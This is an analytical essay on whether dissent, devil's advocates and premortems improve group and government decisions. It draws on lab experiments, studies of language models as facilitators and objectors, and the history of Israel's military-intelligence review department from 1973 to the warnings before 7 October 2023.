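| Everyone had all the information | 19 of 19 | 100% |
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and none preferred C | 12 of 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred C | 26 of 42 | 62% |

Disagreement improved decisions even when no one in the group favoured C, the best pilot. Groups with any disagreement talked for an average of about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for the others, and brought up 71% of the available information rather than 54%. They were also less inclined to repeat points that supported their own preferences. In the statistical analysis, more discussion of C accounted for their better decisions. Disagreement helped much more when a dissenter favoured C. About three-quarters of the groups that disagreed but had no such dissenter still hired the wrong pilot.

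These figures are strong evidence that a dissenter who is right helps a group. The evidence that a wrong dissenter helps is weaker, because the difference between 7% and 26% is only just statistically significant. Stasser and Titus looked for a similar effect in 1985 by setting up two opposing factions in a group, and found no improvement. The 2006 assignment also wasn't fully random. The few students who spotted C despite a misleading sheet may have been better judges of evidence, which would have given their groups an advantage besides the disagreement.

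Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, tested an assigned devil's advocate on a problem where the relevant information was scattered among group members. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely, so the role can bring out scattered information even if nobody sincerely disagrees at the start. These groups also had more affective conflict (personal friction), which the researchers warn could make a good decision harder to carry out. They recommend the technique only for teams already used to criticising one another constructively, and they expect it to help less when the information is harder to piece together.

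The hidden-profile task is probably the closest these experiments come to an own-side assessment, because the group's members hold the relevant facts between them. In a government planning an invasion, one department might know that fuel is short, another that the crews are half trained, and a third that an ally will refuse use of its bases. Each fact might look manageable alone. But officials often lack the participants' reasons to share what they know, and a department that admits to a fuel shortage may be blamed for it. The airline groups knew that one candidate was clearly best, and every member of a successful group had a chance of a prize.

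### Abandoning a failing course of action

People often stick with a losing course of action, or put more into it, because they have already invested in it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. Sending reinforcements to a war that is going badly is similar, but starting a war is a different decision.

In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had people decide how to divide money between two alternatives, first alone and then repeatedly in groups of three. Some groups agreed at the outset and others did not, and some groups of each kind assigned a member to play devil's advocate. Escalation fell in the groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate.

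This result complicates the advice to prefer authentic dissent. Perhaps the assigned role gives an existing disagreement a regular place in the discussion, so that sceptics don't have to reopen the argument at every decision. If so, a leader could use a devil's advocate to keep a real argument going, rather than to make up for the lack of one. But the pattern appeared in only one of four kinds of group, in a single experiment with small groups and modest sums, so the experiment needs repeating.

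Reducing escalation may also not improve the outcome, since putting more money into a losing project can be sensible if the remaining cost is small and the chance of recovery is good. The researchers discuss whether the groups' behaviour was rational. The experiment provides evidence of the fourth of the five steps, a changed decision, but not of the fifth.

### Language models as devil's advocates

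People who play devil's advocate may struggle to argue for something they do not believe, and the role can strain their relations with the rest of the team. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) gives these as reasons for using AI instead. It describes a 2024 experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a language model challenged the conclusions of groups making risk predictions. The groups examined the information more carefully and, under some conditions, made better decisions. According to the paper, research of this kind has concentrated on tasks with checkable answers.

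In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect. They gave 138 online groups of three strangers a hidden-profile task about hiring an academic. In two-thirds of the groups, a language model followed the chat and could step in when it rated an intervention as useful enough. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or argue for an alternative if the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. The model did not know the candidates' ratings or which candidate was best. Of the groups with the model, 57% (52 of 92) unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 33% (15 of 46) of those without it. The success rate was the same whether the model addressed the whole group or sent private messages to each member.

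This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether devil's advocacy helped, because nearly everyone received a summary and most also received a devil's-advocate message. The members' information pointed to three different candidates, so the groups probably began with some disagreement and one member leaning towards the right answer. The scoring also required a unanimous vote, and groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement may have come from helping people settle their differences, which is the opposite of a devil's advocate's purpose. An experiment in which some groups received only the devil's-advocate messages would show how much those messages contribute.

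*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with twice as many groups. Its 281 groups each chose a city for a sporting event, another hidden-profile task. Some groups worked unaided, some received one reminder to share information, and others had a human or a language model as facilitator. The model got people to share more of what they knew, but neither it nor the human significantly improved the final choice. Córdova and colleagues think their own model may have done better because its interventions targeted specific problems such as premature agreement. The two experiments also used different tasks and language models, which could explain the difference too.

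Neither experiment included differences in rank, which often keep people quiet. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into groups of four and randomly assigned three members of each group to be "seniors" and one to be the "junior". In one version, a language model regularly posted its own counterarguments, mostly as questions. In the other, the junior could also send the model a private objection, which the model reworded and posted as its own. The researchers expected this disguise to make juniors feel safer.

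The juniors instead felt less safe and less satisfied, although they took a greater part in the discussion. When the model posted only its own counterarguments, the atmosphere became more flexible and people were more satisfied. The researchers suggest that a group may discount objections passed on through a machine. A junior would then see the seniors dismiss his own argument as the computer's opinion. The experiment had only 24 juniors and focused on their experience rather than the quality of the decisions, but it is a reason not to assume that anonymity will solve the problem of silence.

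*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports another experiment, in which a junior found an AI devil's advocate reassuring because "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another doubted that it was worth the mental effort if the decision came out the same. The first reaction suggests that a devil's advocate might make an authentic dissenter more willing to speak, even if its own arguments persuade nobody.

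Nemeth's results give a reason to doubt that a model can replace a sincere dissenter. Everyone knows that a model will object on request, and that would still be true of a more capable model that wrote better arguments. A direct test would give groups the same objection from a model, from a person assigned to object and from someone who believes it. Other research has hidden the machine. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) describes an experiment in which 224 students worked in groups of three. In about a third of the groups, one supposed student was an AI that challenged the others, and in another third it was an AI that supported them. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) found that neither kind of AI teammate significantly changed how much people contributed or how evenly they did so. These measures don't show whether anyone thought or decided differently.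 Even if a disguised objector worked, a cabinet could hardly adopt one, because the other members must not know that it is a machine.

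## Experiments on premortems

A premortem asks every member of a team to object, so nobody has to play devil's advocate. Experiments suggest that it makes people less confident in a plan and helps them think of more ways the plan could fail. In one field trial, teams that used it also made fewer mistakes. But none of these experiments tested whether a premortem helps people decide whether to go ahead or stop.

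### Two reasons why it might work

In Klein's procedure, the leader announces that the plan has failed, and everyone writes down reasons for the failure before the team shares them. There are two main explanations for why this should work better than asking for comments.

In a premortem, the team treats failure as certain. A planner who is asked whether an invasion could fail can say it is unlikely and stop thinking about it, but if she has to imagine that it did fail, she must come up with an explanation. Psychologists call this prospective hindsight, because she is looking back on something that has not happened yet.

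The other is that people feel safe voicing doubts. McDermott (2023) recalls her first premortem, as a new graduate working for Klein, when she felt she had to say something insightful to show that she belonged. A newcomer under that pressure might praise the plan in an ordinary kickoff meeting, but in a premortem the way to impress people is to find a flaw. McKinsey Quarterly describes team members competing to raise the most worrying one. The difference can be striking even among people who study decisions. McDermott reports that at a class Klein taught at a decision-making conference in 2022, people kept their doubts about a plan to themselves when he simply asked for comments.

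Collins's *The premortem* recounts one of Klein's cases, in which a research team had too little time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody mentioned the review during a 90-minute kickoff meeting, but it came up in the premortem. Someone may have only just remembered it or may have been reluctant to bring it up, and it is often hard to tell which explanation applies. The difference matters for an escalation decision because a prompt can help a staff officer who has forgotten a problem, but one who is afraid to raise it needs protection. Most of the experiments test only the effect of prompting, since their participants have no boss to offend.

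### What the 30% figure measures

Articles about premortems often mention a 30% improvement. The figure comes from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which, according to Collins, is the only research Klein cited in his 2007 article. The researchers varied whether people imagined that an event had certainly happened or considered that it might happen. People who treated the event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it.

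The researchers did not judge the quality of the reasons. SUE Behavioural Design, a consultancy that recommends premortems, says the reasons tended to be concrete and episodic, and describes the benefit as "seeing more" rather than automatically "seeing better". The three extra reasons might include the one that will make the plan fail, or they might all be far-fetched. The count also doesn't show whether people made better forecasts.

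Writers have exaggerated the claim as they repeated it. Klein wrote that prospective hindsight improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%, although nobody had checked whether the reasons were correct. The Alliance for Decision Education goes further, telling readers they have "a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes" if they imagine that an event has already occurred. This turns a count of reasons into a success rate for predictions, and that rate is lower than the 50% expected from guessing at random whether a plan will succeed.

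### Whether premortems produce better reasons

A later experiment did assess quality. According to Collins, Gallop and Bischoff (2016) randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan and recommend changes. The plan was to give a torpedo a proximity fuse, which sets off the explosive near a target rather than on contact. Senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used.

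The premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they proposed more effective changes to the plan. The researchers had based the scenario on a real project, and the judges found that the premortem teams were also better at spotting the serious risks that the people on that project had missed.

This experiment is the best evidence that a premortem improves the quality of the reasons people give as well as increasing their number. The participants were the kind of people who run such projects, and the brainstorming teams spent just as long looking for risks, so extra time can't explain the difference. But the 101 participants formed only about 20 teams, and all the teams worked on the same scenario.

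A premortem's advantage may shrink when the alternative also asks people to imagine things going badly. Researchers at Michigan Technological University had 72 people evaluate their group's plan for an engineering task, using either a premortem or an exercise about the worst case. The two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions, though of different kinds. But when 82 participants evaluated a more complex and unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons.

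Organisations that use premortems for their own projects report good results. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems from almost eight years of use at the Savannah River nuclear site. It credited the technique with greatly improving project teams' ability to identify risks. The review is evidence that busy engineers can keep using premortems for years, but it is weaker evidence than the torpedo experiment that premortems work, because practitioners were judging a method their own site had adopted.

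### Lower confidence and better calibration

Klein himself helped to run the best-known test of how a premortem affects confidence. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010), 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak under one of five conditions, which included a premortem, a general critique, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as either list.

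The comparison with a list of cons is the most informative because those students also looked only for faults. The drop was larger after a premortem, which suggests that treating failure as certain has a separate effect. The researchers explained part of the result this way.

The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose most among those who had done the premortem. The increase may be reasonable, since a plan deserves more confidence once its flaws are fixed. It may also be the false reassurance that worried Thomson, in which people feel better about a policy because they have discussed the objections to it. The confidence ratings can't distinguish the two, because they don't measure the quality of the solutions.

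*Premortem*, a 2020 conference poster by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, reports two smaller experiments about a university's plan to make people change their email passwords after a security breach. In the first, 53 students imagined that the plan had failed (the premortem), imagined that it had succeeded, or did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most after the premortem, and only that group differed from the students who did the unrelated task. In the second, with 43 students, a premortem done in a group reduced confidence no more than one done alone. The researchers had expected a larger effect in groups, but with so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. They say that the premortem led to better idea generation, but they report only ratings of confidence and understanding.

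McKinsey Quarterly writes that premortems reduce *over*confidence more than other methods do. Neither of these studies can show that, because lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. Suppose a ministry gives each of 100 plans a 90% chance of success, and 70 succeed. If premortems lower its estimates to 74%, they improve from 20 points too high to 4 points too high. But if another ministry gives each of its 100 plans a 70% chance and 70 succeed, the same 16-point drop makes its accurate estimates too low, and it may abandon plans it should have carried out.

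Friedman's officials resembled the first ministry when they gave quick answers to survey questions. The Canadian intelligence division he mentions was already underconfident, so a premortem might have made its forecasts worse. This suggests holding a premortem on a leader's first impressions rather than on an assessment that several colleagues have already made more cautious.

Better calibration may still not help the first ministry tell its good plans from its bad ones. A team can imagine reasons for any plan to fail, so a premortem might lower confidence in every plan equally, much as a devil's advocate objects to every plan. It would be more useful if confidence fell further for the plans that were going to fail, for example to 60% for the 30 failures and only to 80% for the 70 successes. The average would again be 74%, but the ministry would have some idea which plans to stop. The flu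 and password experiments each used a single plan, so they can't show whether a premortem lowers confidence more for plans that will fail.

### Blaming things outside one's control

People may also become less confident for the wrong reasons. *Problems with Premortems*, a conference poster by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. In the studies, 937 people predicted the results of basketball playoffs, 708 made predictions about fantasy football, and 615 set themselves health goals. The 85 people in the pilot solved anagrams. Each study compared three of four conditions: imagining failure, imagining success, imagining an outcome without knowing whether it was good or bad, and doing nothing.

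Participants who did a premortem were less confident than the others, especially those who imagined success. Some of that gap could be because imagining success raised confidence. The premortem also led people to blame a larger share of their imagined failures on things they couldn't control, such as the weather or bad luck, rather than on their own skill or effort. They were no more likely to try to improve their results, such as by researching the question or updating a prediction.

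Blaming an imagined failure on outside causes is a particular concern when a group assesses its own side. A general staff might attribute its imagined defeat to storms and enemy reinforcements, and become less confident without learning anything about its own supply lines. In a premortem on an AI race, a company could similarly focus on its rival's speed rather than its own safety testing.

But the result may not carry over to a planning team. Someone who predicts basketball games has no control over them, so blaming bad luck can be accurate. A person working alone also has no colleagues to point out his mistakes. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) studied ten teams, with 68 members in total, that held premortems early in a year-long project to make a game. The teams mostly blamed the execution of their design, poor communication among themselves,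 and games that were too complex, all of which were within their control. The sample was small and there was no comparison group, but the teams' lists are some evidence that people can find fault with their own side in a premortem.

### Whether teams do better

The game developers were less good at acting on what they found. On average, a team listed 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them, and most teams found solutions to the main problems. Of the five steps from objection to outcome, the teams produced the objection and heard it, but surprisingly few made the most obvious change to their plans, which was to simplify the game.

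*Premortem light*, a talk from 2016, reports more encouraging results from a trial with Michigan Tech students training to become military officers in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps. The cadets completed six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used a short premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. When they used the premortem, the teams made better plans, were less prone to fixate on one approach, and made fewer errors. They took no longer overall to complete the challenges.

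This trial measured performance as well as opinions about a plan, so it is evidence for the fifth step, a better outcome. Because the same teams used both methods, the result can't be due to one group having better cadets. The talk gives the number of cadets as 48, but the final count appears to have been 52. The difference hardly matters, because the cadets worked in teams and there were far fewer teams than cadets on either count.

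The cadets could probably also change their plans more easily. They had only just seen the problem, and a new approach took them only a few minutes, whereas a game developer who simplifies the design has to give up features the team wanted to make. A government that has announced its aims and moved its troops is more like the developer, so the cadets' improvement may overstate how much a premortem would improve plans for an invasion.

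### Whether poor results reflect misuse

In 2019, Klein and two former investors, Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, wrote *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid*, a paper on the misuse of premortems on Wall Street. Capital Allocators' *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis* describes the paper as a detailed look at how to do a premortem properly. If people often do premortems badly, poor results may reflect how they used the procedure rather than the procedure itself.

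This is a fair defence against some of the evidence. The paper predates the poster by Gandhi and colleagues, so it was not written in response to those studies, but they do leave out much of what Klein recommends. A person at a computer listing at least two reasons why a prediction went wrong has no team to hear from and no project manager to revise the plan. The studies are better evidence about the effects of imagining failure than about Klein's full procedure.

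The defence is harder to assess because the technique's supporters disagree about how to use it properly. In the example that McKinsey Quarterly recommends, the project leader runs the session and gives the first reason for failure, to show that honesty is welcome. In McKinsey's *Four ways to assess projects and keep them on track*, the strategy professor Dan Lovallo says that neither the chief executive nor the project's champion should run it. SUE Behavioural Design goes further, citing Klein as warning that the fastest way to ruin a premortem is to have the most senior people present. Lovallo expects a session to take half a day to a full day, whereas McDermott passes on tips for finishing in under 30 minutes.

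Premortems are run in so many ways that a supporter can usually blame a failed one on how it was run. Researchers could avoid this by agreeing on a procedure before the experiment and then varying one part of it. A good first step would be to randomly assign whether the boss attends, which would also test whether a premortem makes it safe to voice doubts.

### Deciding whether to go ahead

Lovallo says companies hold premortems after they have decided to proceed, and that the exercise is not designed to change that decision. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, recommends a version for people about to make a big decision, who should go "back to the drawing board" if they find obstacles they can't overcome. The studies described here are much closer to Lovallo's version. They measured people's confidence, the risks they found, how they revised a plan or how well they carried it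 out. None measured whether a premortem made people more likely to call off a bad project or less likely to go ahead with one.

Holding the premortem before the decision might weaken it. Lovallo points out that holding it afterwards changes people's incentives, because someone who names a flaw in a project that is going ahead anyway is helping it succeed. Before the decision, the same remark is an argument against the project, and a leader who wants an invasion may take it that way. Participants may therefore be safest naming flaws when doing so is least likely to stop the project.

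A premortem could still lead to a smaller first step. Lovallo gives the example of a company that built two expensive plants using entirely new technology. He thinks the managers might have built a pilot plant first if they had imagined the technology failing and the company scrapping its investment. This is good advice when a small trial is possible, but a government can't easily test an invasion on a small scale before committing to it.

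The list of reasons could also help leaders decide in advance when to stop. In the same interview, Lovallo and his colleague Tim Koller recommend that managers set targets before a project begins and say what they will do if the project misses them. For example, a manager might expect a plant to reach a certain output by the time the company has spent $100 million. If the plant is producing a quarter of that at three times the expected cost, the company would change course or abandon the project. A general staff that had blamed its imagined defeat on a fuel shortage could likewise set a fuel level below which it would halt the advance. Leaders would still have to keep to these limits, and escalation of commitment would make that harder.

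## Israel's devil's-advocate unit from 1973 to 2026

Experiments are too short to show whether a devil's advocate is still useful after years of objecting to the same colleagues, but Israel has had one for half a century. After a surprise attack in 1973, the army's Military Intelligence Directorate, which assesses foreign threats, set up a permanent review department to challenge its own assessments. The department has produced some very good objections, but it has rarely persuaded the officers whose views it challenged. It has also focused almost entirely on Israel's enemies rather than Israel's own plans.

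### The surprise of 1973

Before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, Israeli Military Intelligence assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it acquired the long-range strike aircraft it needed to neutralise the Israeli air force. *Between Two Failures*, by the historian Uri Bar-Joseph, shows that there was once good evidence for this assumption, because Israel's agents reported that Egyptian generals thought the same. But in October 1972, President Sadat told his high command that he would fight without waiting for more weapons. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, obtained a record of the meeting. Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, and Yona Bandman, who ran its Egyptian branch, still refused to believe that Egypt would attack without the aircraft.

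They explained away the later warnings too. In April 1973, excellent sources reported that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Egypt then postponed the war at Syria's request, and the apparent false alarm made the two men more confident. In early October, they took the Egyptian build-up along the Suez Canal for an exercise. When some signs no longer fitted an exercise, they concluded that Egypt feared an Israeli attack. Zeira had promised ministers several days' warning of any war, relying on listening devices hidden in Egypt. He ordered his officers not to switch the devices on, but let ministers believe the devices were working.

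Military Intelligence had authentic dissenters. Albert Sudai, who ran the political section of Bandman's own branch, spent the week before the war telling colleagues that it was coming. Several other branch heads and the commander of the main eavesdropping unit were also worried. But Zeira told ministers flatly that war was unlikely and did not mention the disagreement. In terms of the five steps from objection to outcome, the right objection was raised but never reached the decision-makers. Letting Sudai speak to the cabinet would have been a more direct remedy than assigning someone to argue his case.

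In *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, the columnist Amir Oren (2022) argues that Prime Minister Golda Meir and Defence Minister Moshe Dayan expected the army to repel an invasion easily. With an election three weeks away, they thought acting on the warnings would be worse than waiting. If Oren is right, misjudging Israel's own army contributed to the disaster, and a better assessment of Egypt would have corrected only part of the mistake.

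Bar-Joseph thinks better of the ministers. Three days before the war, Dayan said that Syria worried him more than Egypt. The canal and the Sinai desert protected Israel from Egypt, he said, but Israeli villages lay close to the Syrian border with no serious obstacle in between. Bar-Joseph considers this good risk management, while Oren considers Dayan's remarks about the canal complacent. Dayan may have ranked the two fronts correctly but overrated the canal's protection.

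### What the Agranat Commission recommended

A commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court, recommended removing two commanders and three senior intelligence officers. It also concluded that Military Intelligence had a monopoly on assessing threats. To end the monopoly, it mainly proposed giving the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry stronger research staffs and the prime minister an intelligence adviser (Oren, 2022, *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis?*). One commissioner, the former chief of staff Yigael Yadin, had proposed much the same in 1963, ten years before the failure.

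The devil's advocate appears to have been Military Intelligence's own addition. Oren does not include it in the commission's main proposals. In *The "Perfect Storm" That Led to the Intelligence Failure of 7 October*, Yossi Kuperwasser, a retired brigadier general, lists four safeguards that followed the war and attributes only one to the commission, the spread of assessment to other bodies. He credits Military Intelligence with the other three, which were the review department, a rule that anyone who disagreed with the official assessment must circulate a "different opinion" paper, and a system for handling warnings of war. That system included a daily discussion and a list of enemy actions that required a warning even if they had an innocent explanation. The department's historians trace the devil's advocate and the other reforms to the war and the commission together.

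One early effect of the failure was excessive caution. When Syria seemed to be preparing another attack in 1974, Zeira's successor gave Dayan a list of 18 possibilities. Such a long list protected him from blame for missing one, but it can't have helped the minister much in deciding whether to call up reservists.

Many people know the Israeli system from the film *World War Z*, in which a Mossad official explains how Israel prepared for a plague of zombies. If nine of the ten members of a national council agree that a threat isn't real, the tenth must assume they are wrong and investigate. Maarachot's *The Devil's Advocate*, a Hebrew history of the review department by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza (2023), compares this to advice from the investor John Templeton, who told people to trust ten engineers who agree on how to build a bridge but avoid a share that ten analysts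 all call cheap.

In practice, the devil's advocate is a small standing department inside Military Intelligence rather than a member of a council that makes the decision. Its officers choose which assessments to challenge, whether or not everyone else agrees. They have seldom written a full case for the opposite view.

### How the department works

A colonel has usually run the review department (Makhleket HaBakara), which is separate from the much larger research division that writes the assessments. The department depends heavily on the head of Military Intelligence. It has been most effective when he trusted the colonel in charge, according to *Intelligence Supervision*, which Israel's Institute for National Security Studies published as a review of the Maarachot history.

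The Maarachot history distinguishes four ways in which the department can challenge an assessment:

| Approach | How its argument relates to the official assessment | What the reviewers write |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | The opposite | A full case, whether or not they believe it |
| Shadow assessment | Parallel | Their own conclusions from the same intelligence |
| Alternative thinking | Different | A full case built on questions that the researchers have missed |
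| Peer review | A closer look at the same argument | Notes on its strengths, weaknesses and unclear points |

The unit's most famous product is the devil's-advocate paper, known by the Talmudic phrase *ipcha mistabra* ("the opposite is more likely"). It opens with a short statement of the official view. If the research division thinks that Hamas does not intend to fight this summer, the author argues that it does. The author presents everything that supports this claim and leaves out the rest, as a lawyer would, so that the decision-maker can compare two complete cases.

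Stating the official view is often hard. The historians cite an assessment that war has become more likely because of the danger of miscalculation. It doesn't give a probability, so a reviewer can't argue the opposite, and the researchers can claim to have been right whether or not war breaks out. Making researchers state a view that could turn out wrong may be useful even if the reviewers never write their paper.

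Kuperwasser thinks the department lost influence over the years mainly because people realised that it did not necessarily believe its own papers. A shadow assessment avoids this problem because the reviewers report what they think. If they agree with the researchers, the decision-maker can be somewhat more confident in the conclusion, but less so than if the two groups had used different sources.

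But a shadow assessment takes far more work. Yossi Ben-Ari, a former senior officer in Military Intelligence, recalled shutting himself in a room for a month to check whether Yasser Arafat had started the Palestinian uprising of 2000. He went through all the intelligence, found no evidence that Arafat had ordered it, and concluded that the directorate's leaders were wrong to hold him responsible. A small department can't do this for every important judgement, and the growing volume of intelligence has made such reviews harder.

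Reviewers must also decide how much to antagonize the researchers. They can gather tips in corridors and publish a rival view without notice, which unsettles the researchers but makes them less inclined to share what they know. Or they can work with the researchers and show them drafts, but then the reviewers may start to think like the researchers. The historians recommend a middle course. They also warn that a department will look biased if it writes too often about one subject and will soon be forgotten if it writes too little.

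### The enemy's plans but not the army's

INSS reports that some commanders wanted the department to examine Israel's own forces (the "blue" side) as well as the enemy (the "red" side). Several of its heads tried to review military operations, intelligence collection or the development of the armed forces, but according to the Maarachot history, they struggled to establish their legitimacy, expertise and relevance. The department eventually returned to reviewing intelligence. The historians think it should examine other matters only occasionally, on orders from above, and preferably when those matters are close to intelligence research, such as priorities for collecting information or what an operation needs to achieve.

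This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use such a unit to test an assessment of their own side. It doesn't show that the method fails on one's own plans, because the department never had a secure position from which to try. An intelligence officer may know a lot about Hezbollah but very little about Israeli tank maintenance, and the officers who do know about maintenance have no obvious reason to accept his criticism. A unit meant to challenge an invasion plan would probably need its own logisticians and operational planners, and a clear order from someone who outranks the people making the plan.

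The Mossad and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, tried to copy the department, but INSS describes their efforts as limited and unsuccessful. It says an attempt to create a joint body for the whole intelligence community failed too. In 1999, the State Comptroller of Israel found that the research bodies' responsibilities under the wider plan for competing assessments were not defined clearly enough.

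Tamir Hayman, who headed Military Intelligence from 2018 to 2021, decided to make the department civilian. Civilians might worry less about promotion when they criticise a general, but they might find it harder to get his attention. The department can't have become entirely civilian, since press reports about the warnings of 2023 describe its head as an officer.

### The withdrawal from Lebanon

In the Maarachot history, Shmuel Even, Shlomo Kashi and Victor Israel, three former officers who took part in the department's work, describe its best-known cases. The first concerns the strip of southern Lebanon that Israel occupied as a buffer against Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed Lebanese movement. Israeli casualties there were mounting in the late 1990s, but Military Intelligence advised against leaving without Syria's consent because it expected Hezbollah to follow the army to the border and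 attack northern Israel.

On 27 March 1998, Even, then head of the department, issued an *ipcha mistabra* paper arguing that a unilateral withdrawal would greatly reduce attacks on Israel for at least the next few years. He reasoned that Hezbollah, Syria and Lebanon had wanted the Israelis out for years and would not risk bringing them back. He also argued that people in southern Lebanon wanted to rebuild and that Syria feared Israeli retaliation. He repeated the case in May 1999. The leaders of Military Intelligence discussed his papers at several meetings and rejected them.

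Ehud Barak became prime minister that summer, determined to leave Lebanon by July 2000 with or without an agreement. Kashi took over the department in November and sent out more papers. The research division's northern section wrote its own devil's-advocate paper, which did not change the official assessment either. Barak's office was more receptive, and Even and colleagues write that the papers helped him in his discussions. The army left Lebanon in late May 2000. Attacks across the border fell, and until 2006 Hezbollah concentrated most of them on one disputed area. Yossi Baidatz, a former head of the research division, has called this the department's greatest success.

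Even's forecast was good, but the papers probably did not change the decision, because Barak had already made up his mind. They gave him expert support against his own generals, which may have been valuable to him but is much easier than talking a leader out of a plan.

The department's two heads also gave incompatible reasons for forecasting fewer attacks across the border. According to Even, Hezbollah badly wanted the withdrawal and would protect what it had won. Kashi thought Hezbollah wanted Israel to stay, because the occupation justified its weapons, and he expected an Israeli departure to be one of the group's greatest failures. Hezbollah went on to build a far stronger arsenal, which makes Kashi's view look doubtful. The quiet border also does not resolve another of Military Intelligence's worries, that Palestinians would see the withdrawal as a victory and imitate Hezbollah.

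Even this case was mostly about the enemy. According to Even and colleagues, Military Intelligence assessed only the enemy's side of the withdrawal from Lebanon, and its head was not invited to the government's discussion. Uri Lubrani, the government's coordinator for Lebanon, and his deputy came up with the practical solution of leaving in line with a United Nations resolution.

### The missile, the reactor and the Arab Spring

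Kashi's next case began in April 2003, when he was teaching naval intelligence officers to start from a hypothesis and then look for evidence. The class chose to examine whether Hezbollah had weapons designed to hit Israeli ships. The official answer was no. Kashi asked whether Iran made such missiles, whether it would refuse to supply them, and whether Hezbollah would turn them down. The class knew that Iran made them, saw no reason for it to refuse, and laughed at the last question.

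Kashi then searched the files himself and found several reports that Hezbollah had anti-ship missiles, some pointing to the C-802 model. He wrote to naval intelligence the next day. Nobody replied, and he did not write again, though he checked for new information every month and found none.

On 14 July 2006, two days into a war with Hezbollah, a missile hit the Israeli warship *Hanit* and killed four sailors. That morning, most of the naval intelligence officers at a meeting had said that Hezbollah had no such weapon. In 2003, their predecessors had drafted a reply to a letter from Kashi but never sent it. They wrote that they already knew of the reports, but that it made no sense for Iran to give such an advanced missile to a terrorist organisation. The army's inquiry at first blamed a lack of intelligence. Kashi heard about the inquiry by chance, asked to attend, and described his letter.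 The army then redid that part of the inquiry.

*Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security*, a post on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, lists this among the cases in which the Israeli devil's advocate "has made an impact". But Kashi and his co-authors write that the department was right yet affected neither the navy's assessment nor its preparations. According to the blog, the *Hanit*'s anti-missile system was off because naval intelligence had ruled out the threat. Another Israeli ship was using electronic countermeasures and diverted a missile aimed at it. Even a small chance that Kashi was right would therefore have justified switching the system on, if doing so had few drawbacks.

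The historians admit that their third case, the discovery of Syria's secret nuclear reactor, is really about researchers in Military Intelligence's nuclear branch, not the department. The researchers developed an unusual theory from a few circumstantial clues and kept to it despite scorn and opposition. Their suspicion went from a marginal intelligence concern to a central one during 2006, and by early 2007 it was clear that the reactor existed. The case is evidence for the value of authentic dissent rather than of an assigned devil's advocate.

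The fourth case is the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010. INSS describes it as a surprise and mentions no warning from the department.

### The warnings of September 2023

By 2023, Israel's intelligence services believed that fighting in 2021 had deterred Hamas, the Palestinian movement that ruled Gaza. They thought Hamas wanted quiet so it could improve living conditions there. Aharon Haliva, then head of Military Intelligence, had said publicly in September 2022 that the calm would last at least five years.

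According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, the head of the review department challenged this view four times in the weeks before the attack of 7 October. He sent out papers on 21 and 26 September, spoke at Military Intelligence's annual strategic assessment on 26 September, and spoke again the next day at a weekly debate before the head of Military Intelligence. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because its position was threatened by Israel and Saudi Arabia's moves towards normal relations and by the recovery of the Palestinian Authority, its rival in the West Bank.

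These details come from a letter the officer wrote on 3 December, which Israel's Channel 12 obtained. Kuperwasser writes that it is not known whether the department dissented, and Bar-Joseph writes that, as far as anyone knows, no middle-ranking or senior intelligence officer challenged the belief that Hamas was deterred. The letter is more convincing on this point because the officer gives exact dates and says the papers went to all the decision-makers in the army and the government, many of whom could have contradicted a false claim. But the officer was writing after the attack and may have remembered the warnings as clearer than they were.

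On 7 October, thousands of Hamas fighters broke through the border fence and attacked Israeli towns and army bases. The officer had been right that Hamas was not deterred and that a confrontation was near, but his warning, as reported, did not mention a mass ground assault. A commander who believed the warning might have prepared for rockets, which earlier confrontations with Hamas had usually involved.

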